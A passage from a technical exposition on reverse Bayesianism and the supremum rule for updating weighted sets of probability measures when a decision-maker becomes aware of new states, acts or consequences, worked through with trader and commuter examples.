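The proof assumes that each new non-null state is part of an old non-null state, so the probabilities of the events E(s) sum to 1. Since the ratios of these probabilities are preserved, the probabilities are too, so π′(E(s)) = π(s). Here is one way the trader could split her four states.

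| | From s1 | From s2 | From s3 | From s4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoats make a profit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Raincoats make a loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The theorem fixes only the column totals, so she could also split each old probability in half, which would make raincoats equally likely to make a profit or a loss. In Schipper's terms, her old measure is the marginal of her new one, so she recovers it by adding up the parts of each old state. Without projection consistency, she could give the two parts of s4 a probability of 0.1 each and take the extra 0.1 from the other states.

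### New links

The proof for new links is the proof for new consequences with updating consistency in place of awareness consistency.

Suppose that the trader gave probability 0.6 to s1 and 0.4 to s2 while she was certain that umbrellas never make a loss, and that after the dry summer she gives s3 and s4 a total of 0.25. The two old states keep the remaining 0.75 in the same proportion, so s1 gets 0.45 and s2 gets 0.3. If she later learns that the summer's losses were an accounting error and that umbrellas never make a loss, then by the theorem she returns to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, which is ordinary conditioning.

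In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, Newtonian mechanics predicts that light from a forward-moving flashlight travels faster than usual by the speed of the flashlight. Physicists found that it travels at its usual speed, a result they had thought impossible and now had to regard as necessary. Every state that a Newtonian considered feasible then becomes null, so no pair of old states remains whose probability ratio the rule could preserve.

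Karni and Vierø handle several simultaneous discoveries by applying the theorems in turn. If the trader learns about hail and raincoats on the same morning, she has three acts and three consequences, and so 3³ = 27 conceivable states. The expansion due to hail first reduces the probability of s1 from 0.4 to 0.32. Adding raincoats then divides that 0.32 among three states, in which selling raincoats leads to a profit, a loss or the destruction of the stall.

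### From beliefs back to choices

To prove the converse, suppose that the trader maximises expected utility at both levels of awareness, that her utilities for the old consequences agree, and that she preserves the old ratios. She satisfies the five expected-utility axioms because anyone who maximises expected utility with a non-constant utility function does. She satisfies invariant risk preferences because she ranks lotteries over the old consequences by the same function before and after the discovery.

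For awareness consistency, take acts f* and g* that agree on the new states. Since π*(s) = π*(S)π(s) for each old state, the difference between their expected utilities is

Σ_S [U(f(s)) − U(g(s))]π*(s) = π*(S) × Σ_S [U(f(s)) − U(g(s))]π(s).

The right-hand side is the old difference between f and g multiplied by a positive number, so it has the same sign and her preference cannot reverse. In the earlier example with two tickets, the s2 ticket's advantage was 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. After the trader learns about hail, it is 2.4 − 2.24 = 0.16, and it would still be 0.16 if both tickets also paid the same large prize in hail. The calculation for new links is the same. For new acts the multiplier is 1, so the difference itself does not change, and projection consistency follows.

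The converse needs the condition on utilities as well as the condition on ratios. The trader who switches from a certain 40 to the coin toss after hearing about hail could still keep her probabilities in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism as a rule about beliefs is therefore weaker than choice invariance, and implies it only for someone who maximises expected utility and whose utilities for the old consequences do not change.

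### The meaning of "reverse"

Chakravarty and colleagues say reverse Bayesianism gets its name because, after an expansion, the old measure is the Bayesian update of the new one, conditional on the old state space. If the trader became certain that hail was impossible, she would divide 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08 by 0.8 and return to her original probabilities.

*Unforeseen Evidence* points out that, after an expansion, the new measure conditional on the old space extends the old measure. The new measure itself therefore does not simply keep the old numbers and add more for the new states. The name "reverse Bayesianism" suits a refinement less well, because the trader recovers her old beliefs by adding up the probabilities of each state's parts, without conditioning.

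Conditioning has one answer, but its reverse has many. Let δ be the total probability of the new states. Then the rule for an expansion is

π*(s) = (1 − δ)π(s) for every s in S,

and any δ between 0 and 1 satisfies it. If the trader gives hail's five states a total of 0.02, her old states get 0.392, 0.294, 0.196 and 0.098. If she gives them 0.9, the old states get 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Both revisions preserve the proportions 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, and conditioning either measure on the old states gives back 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

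### The probability of the new possibility

The theorems don't determine δ or how it is distributed among the new states. Chakravarty and colleagues borrow a term from econometrics and say that reverse Bayesianism "partially identifies" the new measure. They determine the missing probabilities by assuming act independence and adding information about how likely the newly discovered results are.

Setting aside probability for the unknown in advance does not determine how much a new discovery should receive either. Schipper describes an urn from which a person expects to draw a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue ball with probability 1/4 and a ball of some new colour with probability 1/4. When she discovers green, she can leave red and blue unchanged and divide the last quarter, giving 1/16 to green and 3/16 to the colours she still hasn't seen. But many other divisions would also preserve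 the ratio of red to blue.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar one. Conditioning determines a person's new probabilities only once she has a prior, which the theory does not supply. Savage derived the prior from her preferences, and an economist can likewise derive the probability of hail from the trader's preferences after the discovery. The new probability of one old state is enough to find δ. If the trader's bets imply that s1 now has a probability of 0.32, then 1 − δ is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The other old states then have probabilities of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, and the new ones have 0.2 in total.

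This reply works for an observer who wants to predict the trader's choices, but it is less useful to the trader. Her old probabilities determine her new ones when a forecast rules out sun, but when a neighbour mentions hail, she has to make a new judgement about its probability, and her decision may depend on it. Her expected utilities in the original problem were 62 for ice cream and 47 for umbrellas. If their utilities in hail are −200 and 150, as in the earlier example, she should stock ice cream when the probability of hail is below 15/365, or about 4 per cent, and umbrellas when it is higher.

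## Weighted probability measures and the supremum rule

The 2013 theorems describe a person whose beliefs fit a single probability measure, but many people cannot settle on one. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (Halpern 2013) compares a coin that a person knows to be fair with a coin whose bias she does not know. With a single measure, she would presumably give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, although she knows much more about the fair coin. Economists call uncertainty about which probabilities are right "ambiguity". A person who faces ambiguity has no single ratio of probabilities to preserve when she discovers a new possibility.

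She could represent her ambiguity by a set of measures, such as all those that give heads a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. But it is hard to see why the set should include a probability of 2/3 and exclude a slightly higher one, and the set cannot represent the belief that the bias is probably small. Using this set also prevents her from learning from the tosses. If 12 of the first 20 are heads, her range for the next toss is still 1/3 to 2/3, because each measure treats the tosses as independent, so conditioning on the results doesn't change the probability it gives to heads.

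To deal with these problems, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung attached a weight to each measure. Their paper *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) explains how to choose with these weights and how to revise them after learning something. Their papers on weighted sets give no rule for awareness growth. The supremum rule extends reverse Bayesianism to weighted sets, and the proofs given here derive it from Halpern and Leung's definitions.

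### Weights and regret

A weighted set of measures consists of pairs (Pr, α), where Pr is a probability measure on the state space and α is its weight, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how seriously the person takes that measure. The weights need not add up to 1, but their supremum must be 1. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, so for a finite set it is the largest member.

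The person chooses by comparing regrets. The regret of an act in a state is the utility of the best available act in that state minus the utility of the act itself. The available acts form the menu, M. In symbols, the regret of f in state s is

reg(f, s) = max over g in M of u(g(s)) − u(f(s)).

The weighted expected regret of f is the supremum, over all the pairs (Pr, α), of

α × Σ Pr(s) reg(f, s),

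and she picks the act for which this number is smallest.

Suppose a commuter must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 7 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 1 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Her regret from leaving it would be 7 − 1 = 6 in rain, and her regret from carrying it would be 10 − 7 = 3 on a dry day. In the radio forecast, the probability of rain is 0.3, and she gives that measure a weight of 1. In a newspaper forecast she trusts less, the probability is 0.8, and she gives that measure a weight of 0.5.

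| | Radio (rain 0.3, weight 1) | Newspaper (rain 0.8, weight 0.5) | Weighted expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 × 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Leave | 1 × 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.4 | 2.4 |

She carries the umbrella. If she relied on the radio alone, she would leave it at home, since 1.8 is less than 2.1. With one measure, minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising expected utility. With several measures, all weighted 1, the rule becomes minimax expected regret, which economists had already studied. Halpern and Leung's rule also covers several measures with unequal weights.

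Other theorists had used similar weights. Halpern credits Peter Walley with suggesting, in 1997, putting a possibility measure on probability measures. A possibility measure gives a set the largest value among its members, rather than their sum as a probability measure does. In *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, the statistician Marco Cattaneo proposed choosing the decision that minimises the largest plausibility-weighted loss. Halpern and Leung's rule has the same form, with regret in place of loss.

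### How learning changes the weights

When the person learns that an event E is true, she conditions each measure on E. She also multiplies each measure's weight by the probability that measure had given to E, then rescales the weights so that their supremum is 1 again. Halpern and Leung call this likelihood updating. If two different measures become identical after conditioning, the resulting measure gets the larger of the two products as its weight before rescaling.

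In one of Halpern's examples, a person gives a weight of 1 to every measure on which the probability of heads, β, is between 1/3 and 2/3. The coin lands heads. The weight of each measure becomes β/(2/3), so the measure with β = 2/3 still has a weight of 1, while the one with β = 1/3 falls to 1/2. The next toss lands tails, and the weights become 4β(1 − β), which is 1 for the fair coin and 8/9 for the measures with β = 1/3 and β = 2/3. As she keeps tossing the coin, the weight of the true bias almost surely approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, so her choices approach those of someone who maximises expected utility with the true probabilities.

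An alternative is to condition each measure but leave its weight unchanged, which Halpern and Leung call measure-by-measure updating. They illustrate its drawback with a robot that has fallen downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs were low, one cupcake broke, and if they were high, ten did. The robot gives both hypotheses a weight of 1. A passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake broke and about 0.35 if ten did. Likelihood updating reduces the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis to about 0.39. Measure-by-measure updating leaves it at 1, and would do so even if the passer-by had found the first 990 cupcakes intact.

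Halpern and Leung restrict likelihood updating to cases in which the same measure generates all the observations. If someone tosses a different coin each time, the earlier results don't help predict the next one.

### The supremum rule for a refinement

Suppose the commuter realises that rain can come with or without wind, a distinction she had never made. Her old state "rain" splits into windy rain and calm rain. A measure Q on the new states extends an old measure Pr if Pr is the marginal of Q, meaning that Q's probabilities for the parts of each old state add up to Pr's probability for that state. For example, a measure that gives 0.2 to windy rain, 0.1 to calm rain and 0.7 to dry weather extends the radio measure, which gives 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to dry weather.

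Her old decision about the umbrella doesn't depend on wind. Each act on the old menu has the same utility in windy rain as in calm rain, so its regret is also the same in both. If E(s) is the event made up of the parts of old state s, the expected regret of an act f under Q is therefore

Σ Q(E(s)) reg(f, s),

where the sum runs over the old states. Only the marginal of Q appears in this formula, so all the extensions of Pr give f the same expected regret as Pr did. They can differ only in their weights, and the one with the largest weight makes the largest contribution. Writing β for new weights, we can group the new measures by their marginals. The weighted expected regret of f is then the supremum, over all the marginals Pr, of

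(supremum of β over the extensions of Pr) × Σ Pr(s) reg(f, s).

This is the same as the old formula if the quantity in brackets is the old weight of Pr. The supremum rule for a refinement is therefore

α(Pr) = sup {β(Q) : Q extends Pr},

where any measure outside the old set counts as having an old weight of 0. If the commuter follows this rule, every act in every old problem has exactly the regret it had before, so none of her choices change.

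Suppose she is unsure how the newspaper's probability of 0.8 divides between windy and calm rain, so she considers one extension in which all the rain is windy and another in which it is all calm. If at least one of them keeps the newspaper's full weight of 0.5, leaving the umbrella still has a weighted expected regret of 2.4, and she carries it. If she instead splits the weight equally, the regret of leaving under either extension is 0.25 × 4.8 = 1.2. The radio measure still gives 1.8, so the weighted expected regret of leaving falls from 2.4 to 1.8. Carrying still has 2.1, so she now leaves the umbrella at home, even though she has learned nothing about whether it will rain.

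*Likelihood-based evaluations* (Cattaneo 2008) defines the weight of a set of measures as the supremum of its members' weights. The rule for a refinement therefore gives the set of an old measure's extensions the old measure's weight. Statisticians use the same operation to remove an unwanted parameter from a likelihood function. For each value of the parameter of interest, they keep the largest likelihood over all values of the unwanted one. The result is called a profile likelihood, and *Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?* (2018) defends it as a genuine likelihood.

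### The supremum rule for an expansion

Now suppose the commuter comes from a city where it never snows, and a colleague mentions snow. The rule then needs a correction, because different measures may assign different total probabilities to the old states.

She still faces an old problem if all the acts on the menu have the same utility in snow. No act is then better than another in snow, so every act has zero regret there. Let S be the old state space and Q(S) the total probability that a new measure Q gives to it. If conditioning Q on S gives the old measure Pr, the expected regret of an act f under Q is

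Q(S) × Σ Pr(s) reg(f, s).

Many new measures may condition to the same Pr. The one with the largest product β(Q) × Q(S) makes the largest contribution. To preserve the commuter's choices, these products need only be proportional to the old weights:

sup {β(Q)Q(S) : Q conditioned on S is Pr} = c × α(Pr),

with the same positive number c for every Pr. The regret of every act in an old problem is then multiplied by c, which leaves their order unchanged.

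Suppose she extends both measures to include snow, giving it a probability of 0.1 under the radio measure and 0.5 under the newspaper measure. The old states then keep a total probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The table compares two ways of setting the new weights.

| Weights of radio and newspaper | Regret of carrying | Regret of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | Leave |
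| 1 and 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.16 | Carry |

If she keeps her old weights, her choice changes. The weighted regret of leaving under the newspaper measure would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.8 = 1.2, which is less than the radio's 1.62. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the products β(Q)Q(S) are 0.9 and 0.45, which are in the same ratio as the old weights, and both regrets are 0.9 times what they were.

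Hearing about snow nearly doubles the weight of the newspaper measure so that the weights return to their original values if she later learns it will not snow. Likelihood updating then multiplies the weights of 1 and 0.9 by 0.9 and 0.5, giving 0.9 and 0.45, and rescaling returns them to 1 and 0.5. If she had kept the weights at 1 and 0.5 when she heard about snow, the same calculation would leave the newspaper with about 0.28. She would have lost confidence in the newspaper because it had given snow a higher probability, even though she would now consider the same states possible as before her colleague spoke.

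The rule for an expansion is thus likelihood updating in reverse. It requires that updating the new weighted set on the old state space gives back the old weighted set. When each set contains a single measure, that measure has weight 1, and the rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

In the full version of their paper, Halpern and Leung (2013) proved an identity that covers this case. If all the acts on a menu agree outside an event E, the regret of each is a fixed multiple of its regret after the person learns E. They used it to show that adding one axiom to those for weighted regret characterises likelihood updating. Roughly, the axiom requires a person to prefer f to g after learning E exactly when she previously preferred f to g with both acts altered to agree outside E. If E is the old state space, the axiom becomes a version of awareness consistency for menus.

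The commuter could keep the newspaper's weight at 0.5 on the grounds that it is as reliable as it ever was. This amounts to measure-by-measure updating in reverse, and it can change her choices when the measures disagree about the probability of snow. If both measures assigned snow the same probability, she could keep the old weights and still satisfy the supremum rule.

### New options on the menu

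Karni and Vierø's awareness consistency applies to any two acts that agree on the new states. If the agent's choices depend on regret, every other act on the menu must also agree with them on those states, because an act she doesn't choose can still affect the regret of the acts she compares.

Discovering a new act can therefore have an effect that is impossible in the 2013 theory. Suppose the commuter learns that she could cycle to work without the umbrella, which has a utility of 14 on a dry day and −10 in rain. Her measures and weights are the original ones. Carrying or leaving the umbrella now involves some regret on a dry day, because cycling would have been better.

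| | Regret in rain | Regret if dry | Radio, weighted | Newspaper, weighted | Weighted expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 | 7 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Leave | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Cycle | 17 | 0 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

She rejects cycling, but when it is available she leaves the umbrella at home, though she would otherwise have carried it. This does not violate choice invariance, because she could not have described the larger menu before the discovery. If cycling becomes impossible again, she goes back to carrying the umbrella. Still, an observer who knows how she ranked the old acts can't be sure how she will rank them once a new one is available, and one of Karni and Vierø's aims was to make such predictions.

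Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, found a similar effect in plans that unfold over time. A student with an exam in two days minimises her worst-case regret by planning to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the menu when she calculates her regret, she plays again, but if she keeps it, she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung proved that a person who learns nothing new and keeps her original menu never reverses her preferences in this way. The supremum rule also depends on keeping the menu fixed.

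### When the rule is necessary

The proofs above show that following the supremum rule is enough to preserve the commuter's old choices. But someone can violate the rule as stated and still preserve them, because different weighted sets can yield the same regrets.

For example, suppose that after distinguishing windy from calm rain, the commuter follows the rule for the radio and newspaper measures but adds a measure that gives rain a total probability of 7/15, with a weight of 0.75. The rule requires this measure to have a weight of 0, because neither of her old measures gives rain a probability of 7/15. But adding it doesn't change her choices in old problems, which depend only on each option's largest weighted regret. Multiplied by its weight, the new measure gives 0.35 to rain and 0.4 to dry weather. These are the averages of the weighted values for the radio measure (0.3 and 0.7) and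 the newspaper measure (0.4 and 0.1). In any old problem, an option's weighted regret under the new measure is therefore the average of its weighted regrets under the other two, so it can't exceed the larger of them.

Halpern and Leung dealt with this by multiplying each measure by its weight, then adding to the resulting set every mixture of its members, everything smaller than a member, and all limits of sequences of members. None of these additions changes any regret. They proved that two weighted sets rank all acts on all menus in the same way only if the enlarged sets are identical.

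The maximal weight of a measure is the largest weight it could have without changing any regret. For instance, the measure that gives rain probability 7/15 has a maximal weight of at least 0.75 before the refinement, although the commuter hadn't listed that measure. The supremum rule, when applied to maximal weights, is necessary as well as sufficient for the discovery to leave all her old rankings unchanged.

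For a refinement, the proof takes the filled-out new set and adds up the parts of each old state. The result is a filled-out set on the old states, because any reduction in the total for an old state can be spread over its parts. This set ranks the old acts as the new set does, so by Halpern and Leung's theorem, the old rankings survive only if it is the same as the filled-out old set. The largest weight that a measure Pr can have in this set is the largest maximal weight among the extensions of Pr, as the rule requires. For an expansion, the proof restricts the new set to the old states and divides by c instead of adding up parts.

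The theorem assumes that we know how the person ranks every act on every menu, but her choices reveal only the best act on each. Halpern and Leung believed that such choices could also characterise their rule, though they had not proved it.

### Learning and discovering in either order

Suppose the commuter discovers the distinction between windy and calm rain on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it will rain. The supremum rule would allow her to reach the same beliefs if she had learned about the rain first and discovered the distinction afterward.

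The proof uses the fact that a new measure gives an old event A the same probability as the old measure it extends. Over the extensions Q of an old measure Pr, the supremum of β(Q)Q(A) is therefore Pr(A) times the supremum of β(Q). By the supremum rule, this equals α(Pr)Pr(A), the product that likelihood updating uses for Pr. Since this is true for every old measure, the weights also agree after rescaling, and the rule still holds after the update.

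Suppose she learns that it will rain before she thinks of wind. Both measures then give rain a probability of 1, so they merge. Multiplying each measure's weight by the probability it gave to rain yields 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for the radio measure and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the newspaper measure. The merged measure takes the larger value, which is rescaled to a weight of 1. Now suppose she thinks of wind first. Let the radio measure give 0.2 to windy rain and 0.1 to calm rain, and let the newspaper measure give 0.4 to each. When she then learns that it will rain, the measures do not merge, because wind is twice as likely as calm under the radio measure and equally likely under the newspaper measure. Their weights are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.4/0.4 = 1. The supremum is 1, which equals the weight of the merged measure they extend, as the rule requires.

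For an expansion, the result follows from Halpern and Leung's proof that the order in which a person learns two events makes no difference under likelihood updating. Suppose the commuter has heard about snow and then learns that an event in her old state space is true. This is equivalent to learning first that it will not snow and then that the event is true. Learning that it will not snow restores her old weighted set, so learning the event then gives her the beliefs she would have had if she had never heard about snow.

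### What the rule leaves open

When a refinement splits an old state into parts, the supremum rule leaves open how each measure's extensions divide the state's probability among those parts, and how many extensions the measure has. At least one extension must have the measure's old weight, or the weights of a sequence of extensions must approach it, but the others can have any smaller weight. These smaller weights affect only new decision problems.

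Suppose the commuter has lent her umbrella to a friend and has only a folding one, which breaks in wind. Carrying the folding umbrella has a utility of 7 in calm rain or dry weather and 0 in windy rain. Leaving it still has a utility of 1 in rain and 10 in dry weather. The radio measure splits its rain equally between windy and calm, so the expected regret is 0.15 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.25 for carrying and 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 for leaving. The newspaper extension in which all the rain is windy has a weight of 0.5, and the one in which all the rain is calm has a weight of w, where w can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

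Carrying the folding umbrella has a weighted expected regret of 2.25 whatever w is. Leaving it at home has a weighted expected regret of 0.9 or 4.8w, whichever is larger. If w is 0.5, the regret of leaving it is 2.4, so she carries it. If w is 0.25, the regret of leaving it is 1.2, so she leaves it at home. Both values of w satisfy the supremum rule and preserve her decision about the sturdy umbrella.

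In an expansion, each measure can give the new states any probability below 1, just as reverse Bayesianism does not determine the probability of hail. The rule then connects the weights with these probabilities. A new measure that gives snow probability 1 can have any weight, even 1, because it gives the old states no probability and so adds no regret to an old problem. A person who began with a single measure can also end up with many, as long as conditioning each of them on the old states gives the original measure. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid have modelled discoveries that create ambiguity in this way.

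### Why second-order probabilities must be summed

Instead of weights, the commuter could assign probabilities to the measures themselves, for example 2/3 to the radio measure and 1/3 to the newspaper measure. These are second-order probabilities. She can average the two measures to get a single probability of rain,

2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47,

and then maximise expected utility. Faced with two tickets of equal value, one that pays on a dry day and one that pays in rain, she prefers the dry ticket.

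Suppose she now thinks of wind and splits the newspaper measure into two extensions. If she followed the supremum rule, she could give each extension 1/3. The total would then be 4/3, so she would have to rescale the three probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Her probability of rain would rise to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, and she would switch to the rain ticket. To avoid this, the extensions must share the newspaper's 1/3 between them. For second-order probabilities μ before the refinement and μ′ after it, the rule that always preserves her old choices is

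μ(Pr) = Σ μ′(Q), summed over the extensions Q of Pr.

The rules differ because adding a second copy of a measure changes an average but not a supremum. Splitting a weight of 0.5 between two extensions of the newspaper measure reduces the largest regret it can contribute, but splitting a probability of 1/3 between them leaves its total contribution to the average unchanged.

Halpern objects to second-order probabilities because averaging makes the ambiguity disappear. A person who has no idea of a coin's bias, and so spreads her second-order probability evenly, treats the coin as if it were fair. But aversion to ambiguity doesn't require the supremum rule. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, a person applies a curved function to her expected utility under each measure before averaging the results with second-order probabilities.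 This makes her averse to ambiguity. But she still takes an average, so she must add up the probabilities of the extensions to preserve her choices after a refinement. In Schipper's second-order model, by contrast, a person acts on whichever prior she considers most probable.

### Maxmin, confidence and variational preferences

Economists model ambiguity aversion more often with worst-case expected utility than with regret. Li (2022), in *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, studies learning in several worst-case models. Under maxmin expected utility, a person judges each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of measures. Under confidence preferences, the person divides the expected utility under each measure by their confidence in that measure before taking the lowest value. Under variational preferences, the person instead adds an amount set for each measure, and a large amount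 has an effect like that of a low weight.

The refinement result also holds for all three, because an old act has the same expected utility under a measure as under any of its extensions.

| Preferences | Value of an act f | Rule for a refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Lowest expected utility | Every old measure has an extension in the new set, and every new measure extends an old one |
| Confidence | Lowest value of expected utility ÷ confidence | Old confidence is the supremum of the extensions' confidence |
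| Variational | Lowest value of expected utility + cost | Old cost is the infimum of the extensions' costs |

The infimum is the largest number that no cost falls below, so for a finite set it is the lowest cost. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) contains a closely related result for maxmin. It considers a person who starts with a set of measures over an unknown parameter and extends them to cover data as well. Her preferences over actions that don't depend on the data stay the same if and only if the extension satisfies a condition called Aumann plausibility.

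Expansions are more difficult. Regret subtracts whatever all the acts have in common, so an outcome they share when it snows has no effect. Under maxmin, the shared outcome can determine which measure is the worst case. Suppose the commuter uses the radio and newspaper measures without weights. Carrying the umbrella is worth 7 for certain, and leaving it is worth 2.8 at worst, so she carries it. After hearing about snow, she gives snow a probability of 0.1 under the radio measure and 0.5 under the newspaper measure, as before.

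| Utility of both acts in snow | Worst case for carrying | Worst case for leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 (newspaper) | Carry |
| 20 | 8.3 (radio) | 8.57 (radio) | Leave |

Conditioning each new measure on the original possibilities gives the corresponding old measure, but her choice still changes if snow is pleasant enough. She carried the umbrella because of the newspaper measure, which now gives snow so much probability that this measure is no longer the worst case.

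One way to prevent this is for the new set to contain every old measure combined with every probability she considers for snow, as long as none of these probabilities is 1. The worst old measure for an act can then be paired with the worst probability of snow for that act, so her old choices stay the same. This is similar to a condition called rectangularity. As Halpern and Leung report, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that rectangularity prevents preference reversals when a maxmin agent learns something, but beliefs often fail to satisfy it in practice.

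For confidence preferences, the size of the correction depends on the shared outcome. These preferences require a worst outcome, with utility 0. If both acts yield it in snow, the expected utility under each new measure is Q(S) times its old value. The commuter must then make the supremum of confidence divided by Q(S) proportional to the old confidence. If she began with confidence of 1 in the radio measure and 0.5 in the newspaper measure, her confidence in the newspaper measure would fall to about 0.28, whereas its weight rose to 0.9 under regret. Li's updating rule, run in reverse, would instead raise her confidence to 0.75. That rule preserves comparisons between an act and a sure outcome when the act also yields that outcome in snow. No level of confidence in the newspaper measure meets both requirements. If the new possibility also includes a consequence below the old worst one, as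 with the trader's wrecked stall, the zero point of utility moves, and old rankings can change for that reason alone.

Variational preferences do somewhat better. Under Li's rule, the penalty on a measure after the person learns E is the lowest value of c(p)/p(E) among the measures p that condition to it, where c(p) is the penalty on p beforehand. In reverse, the rule multiplies each old penalty by Q(S). If all the new measures agree on the probability of every new state, this preserves every old choice, because the outcome the acts share in the new states adds the same amount to each act under every measure. If the measures disagree, the rule preserves only choices between an act and a sure outcome, and only when both yield that outcome in the new states. Maxmin is the special case in which every penalty is either zero or infinite, and the commuter's choices fit this pattern. She still carries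 the umbrella when snow has a utility of 7, the same as carrying it on any other day, but the rule doesn't guarantee this when snow has a utility of 20.

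## How Karni, Vierø and others extended the model, 2015 to 2026

The 2013 theory describes a person who maximises expected utility, believes that her list of possibilities is complete, and never makes a discovery that rules out something she thought possible. Karni, Vierø and others later relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The rule about probability ratios still held in some form after most of these changes, but the rule that old choices stay the same failed more often.

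### Beliefs without expected utility

Many experiments have found that people depart systematically from expected utility. Karni and Vierø therefore replaced it with a weaker assumption, probabilistic sophistication, in their 2015 article. A probabilistically sophisticated person uses a single probability measure to turn each act into a lottery over consequences, then ranks the lotteries by some function V. This function must favour better chances of better consequences but need not be an average of utilities.

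Awareness consistency is too strong for such a person, so Karni and Vierø replaced it with an axiom that applies only to comparisons between a bet and a lottery. The bet yields the best old consequence in one old state and the worst in every other old state. The lottery yields the best old consequence with a known chance η and the worst otherwise, in every state. After the discovery, both options yield this lottery in the new states, and the axiom requires the person to rank them as she did before.

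The resulting theorem has the same rule for beliefs as in 2013, π(s) = π\*(s)/π\*(S). The proof starts from a theorem by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler instead of Anscombe and Aumann's. It cannot cancel the terms for the new states, because V need not be a sum over states, so it proceeds by contradiction. Suppose the trader gave s1 a probability of 0.4 before she heard about hail. Afterwards she gives the new states 0.2 and s1 only 0.24, which is 0.3 of the 0.8 left for the old states. Suppose also that the lottery wins with probability η = 0.35. Before the discovery she preferred the bet on s1, which won with probability 0.4. Now the bet wins with probability 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.31, so she prefers the lottery and violates the axiom. If she had given s1 the required 0.32, the bet would win with probability 0.39 and she would still prefer it. Each option is equivalent to a single chance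 of winning the same prize, so the shape of V doesn't affect her choice.

For other acts it does. Suppose the trader is choosing between a job with a guaranteed wage, worth 40, and a stall that is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing. She gives disappointing outcomes double weight, as she might under Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, so she values a chance p of utility u, with nothing otherwise, at u × p/(2 − p). She then learns of a third state in which neither option pays and gives it a probability of 0.5.

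| | Job | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 100 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 33.3 |
| After | 40 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 13.3 | 100 × 0.25/1.75 ≈ 14.3 |

The two old states are still equally likely, at 0.25 each, so she has followed reverse Bayesianism exactly. Yet she has switched from the job to the stall, even though both yield the same outcome in the new state. Discovering a new act still cannot reverse her ranking of the old acts.

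### Discoveries that rule out old states

The athlete who learned that his painkiller was addictive also learned that taking it would prevent him from competing next month. In 2020, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø changed awareness consistency to allow for discoveries that also rule out old states. Their revised axiom applies only to pairs of acts that yield the same outcome as each other in every state the discovery rules out or adds. If two acts differ in a ruled-out state, the agent's preference between them can reverse, since the agent may have preferred one only for its outcome in that state.

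Under their theorem, the discovery does not change the probability ratio of any two states that are non-null both before and after it. The proof again compares a bet on one state with a lottery, but both acts now yield the worst consequence in the ruled-out states as well as in the new ones. Suppose the news about hail rules out s4 and the trader assigns the new states a total probability of 0.28. The three surviving states share the remaining 0.72 in the ratio 4:3:2, so their probabilities are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.16.

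If the axiom also covered acts that differ in s4, s4 could not become null. Before the discovery, she preferred a profit in s4 to a loss there, other things being equal. Once s4 is null, she is indifferent between the two, which would violate the stronger axiom.

She could reach the same probabilities in two steps, first adding the new states and then conditioning on s4 being false. The timing matters if she has to act between the steps. An athlete who has heard that the drug might end his career, but has not yet realised that it rules out next month, may still take it.

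The theorem allows a discovery to reduce an old probability to zero but not to change the ratios in any other way. Karni and Vierø defend this by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis or support it, but never establish it. That seems a weak reason for treating zero as special. News that makes s4 a hundred times less likely does not falsify it, but does give the trader good reason to change the ratio of s4 to s1. In the athlete's case there is no ratio to preserve, because only one of his old states survives.

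### Act independence and the missing probabilities

None of these theorems determines the probabilities of the new states. Chakravarty and colleagues showed that assuming act independence can supply most of the missing information. Under this assumption, the result of one act gives no information about the result of another, so the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of the results it assigns to the acts.

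The trader had ruled out a loss on umbrellas until a dry summer led her to give it a probability of 0.25. Reverse Bayesianism reduces s1 from 0.6 to 0.45 and s2 from 0.4 to 0.3, but it does not determine how the 0.25 is split between s3 and s4. Act independence does, because it keeps the chance of a profit on ice cream at 0.6 whether or not umbrellas make a loss.

| | Ice cream makes a profit | Ice cream makes a loss | Total |
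|---|---|---|---|
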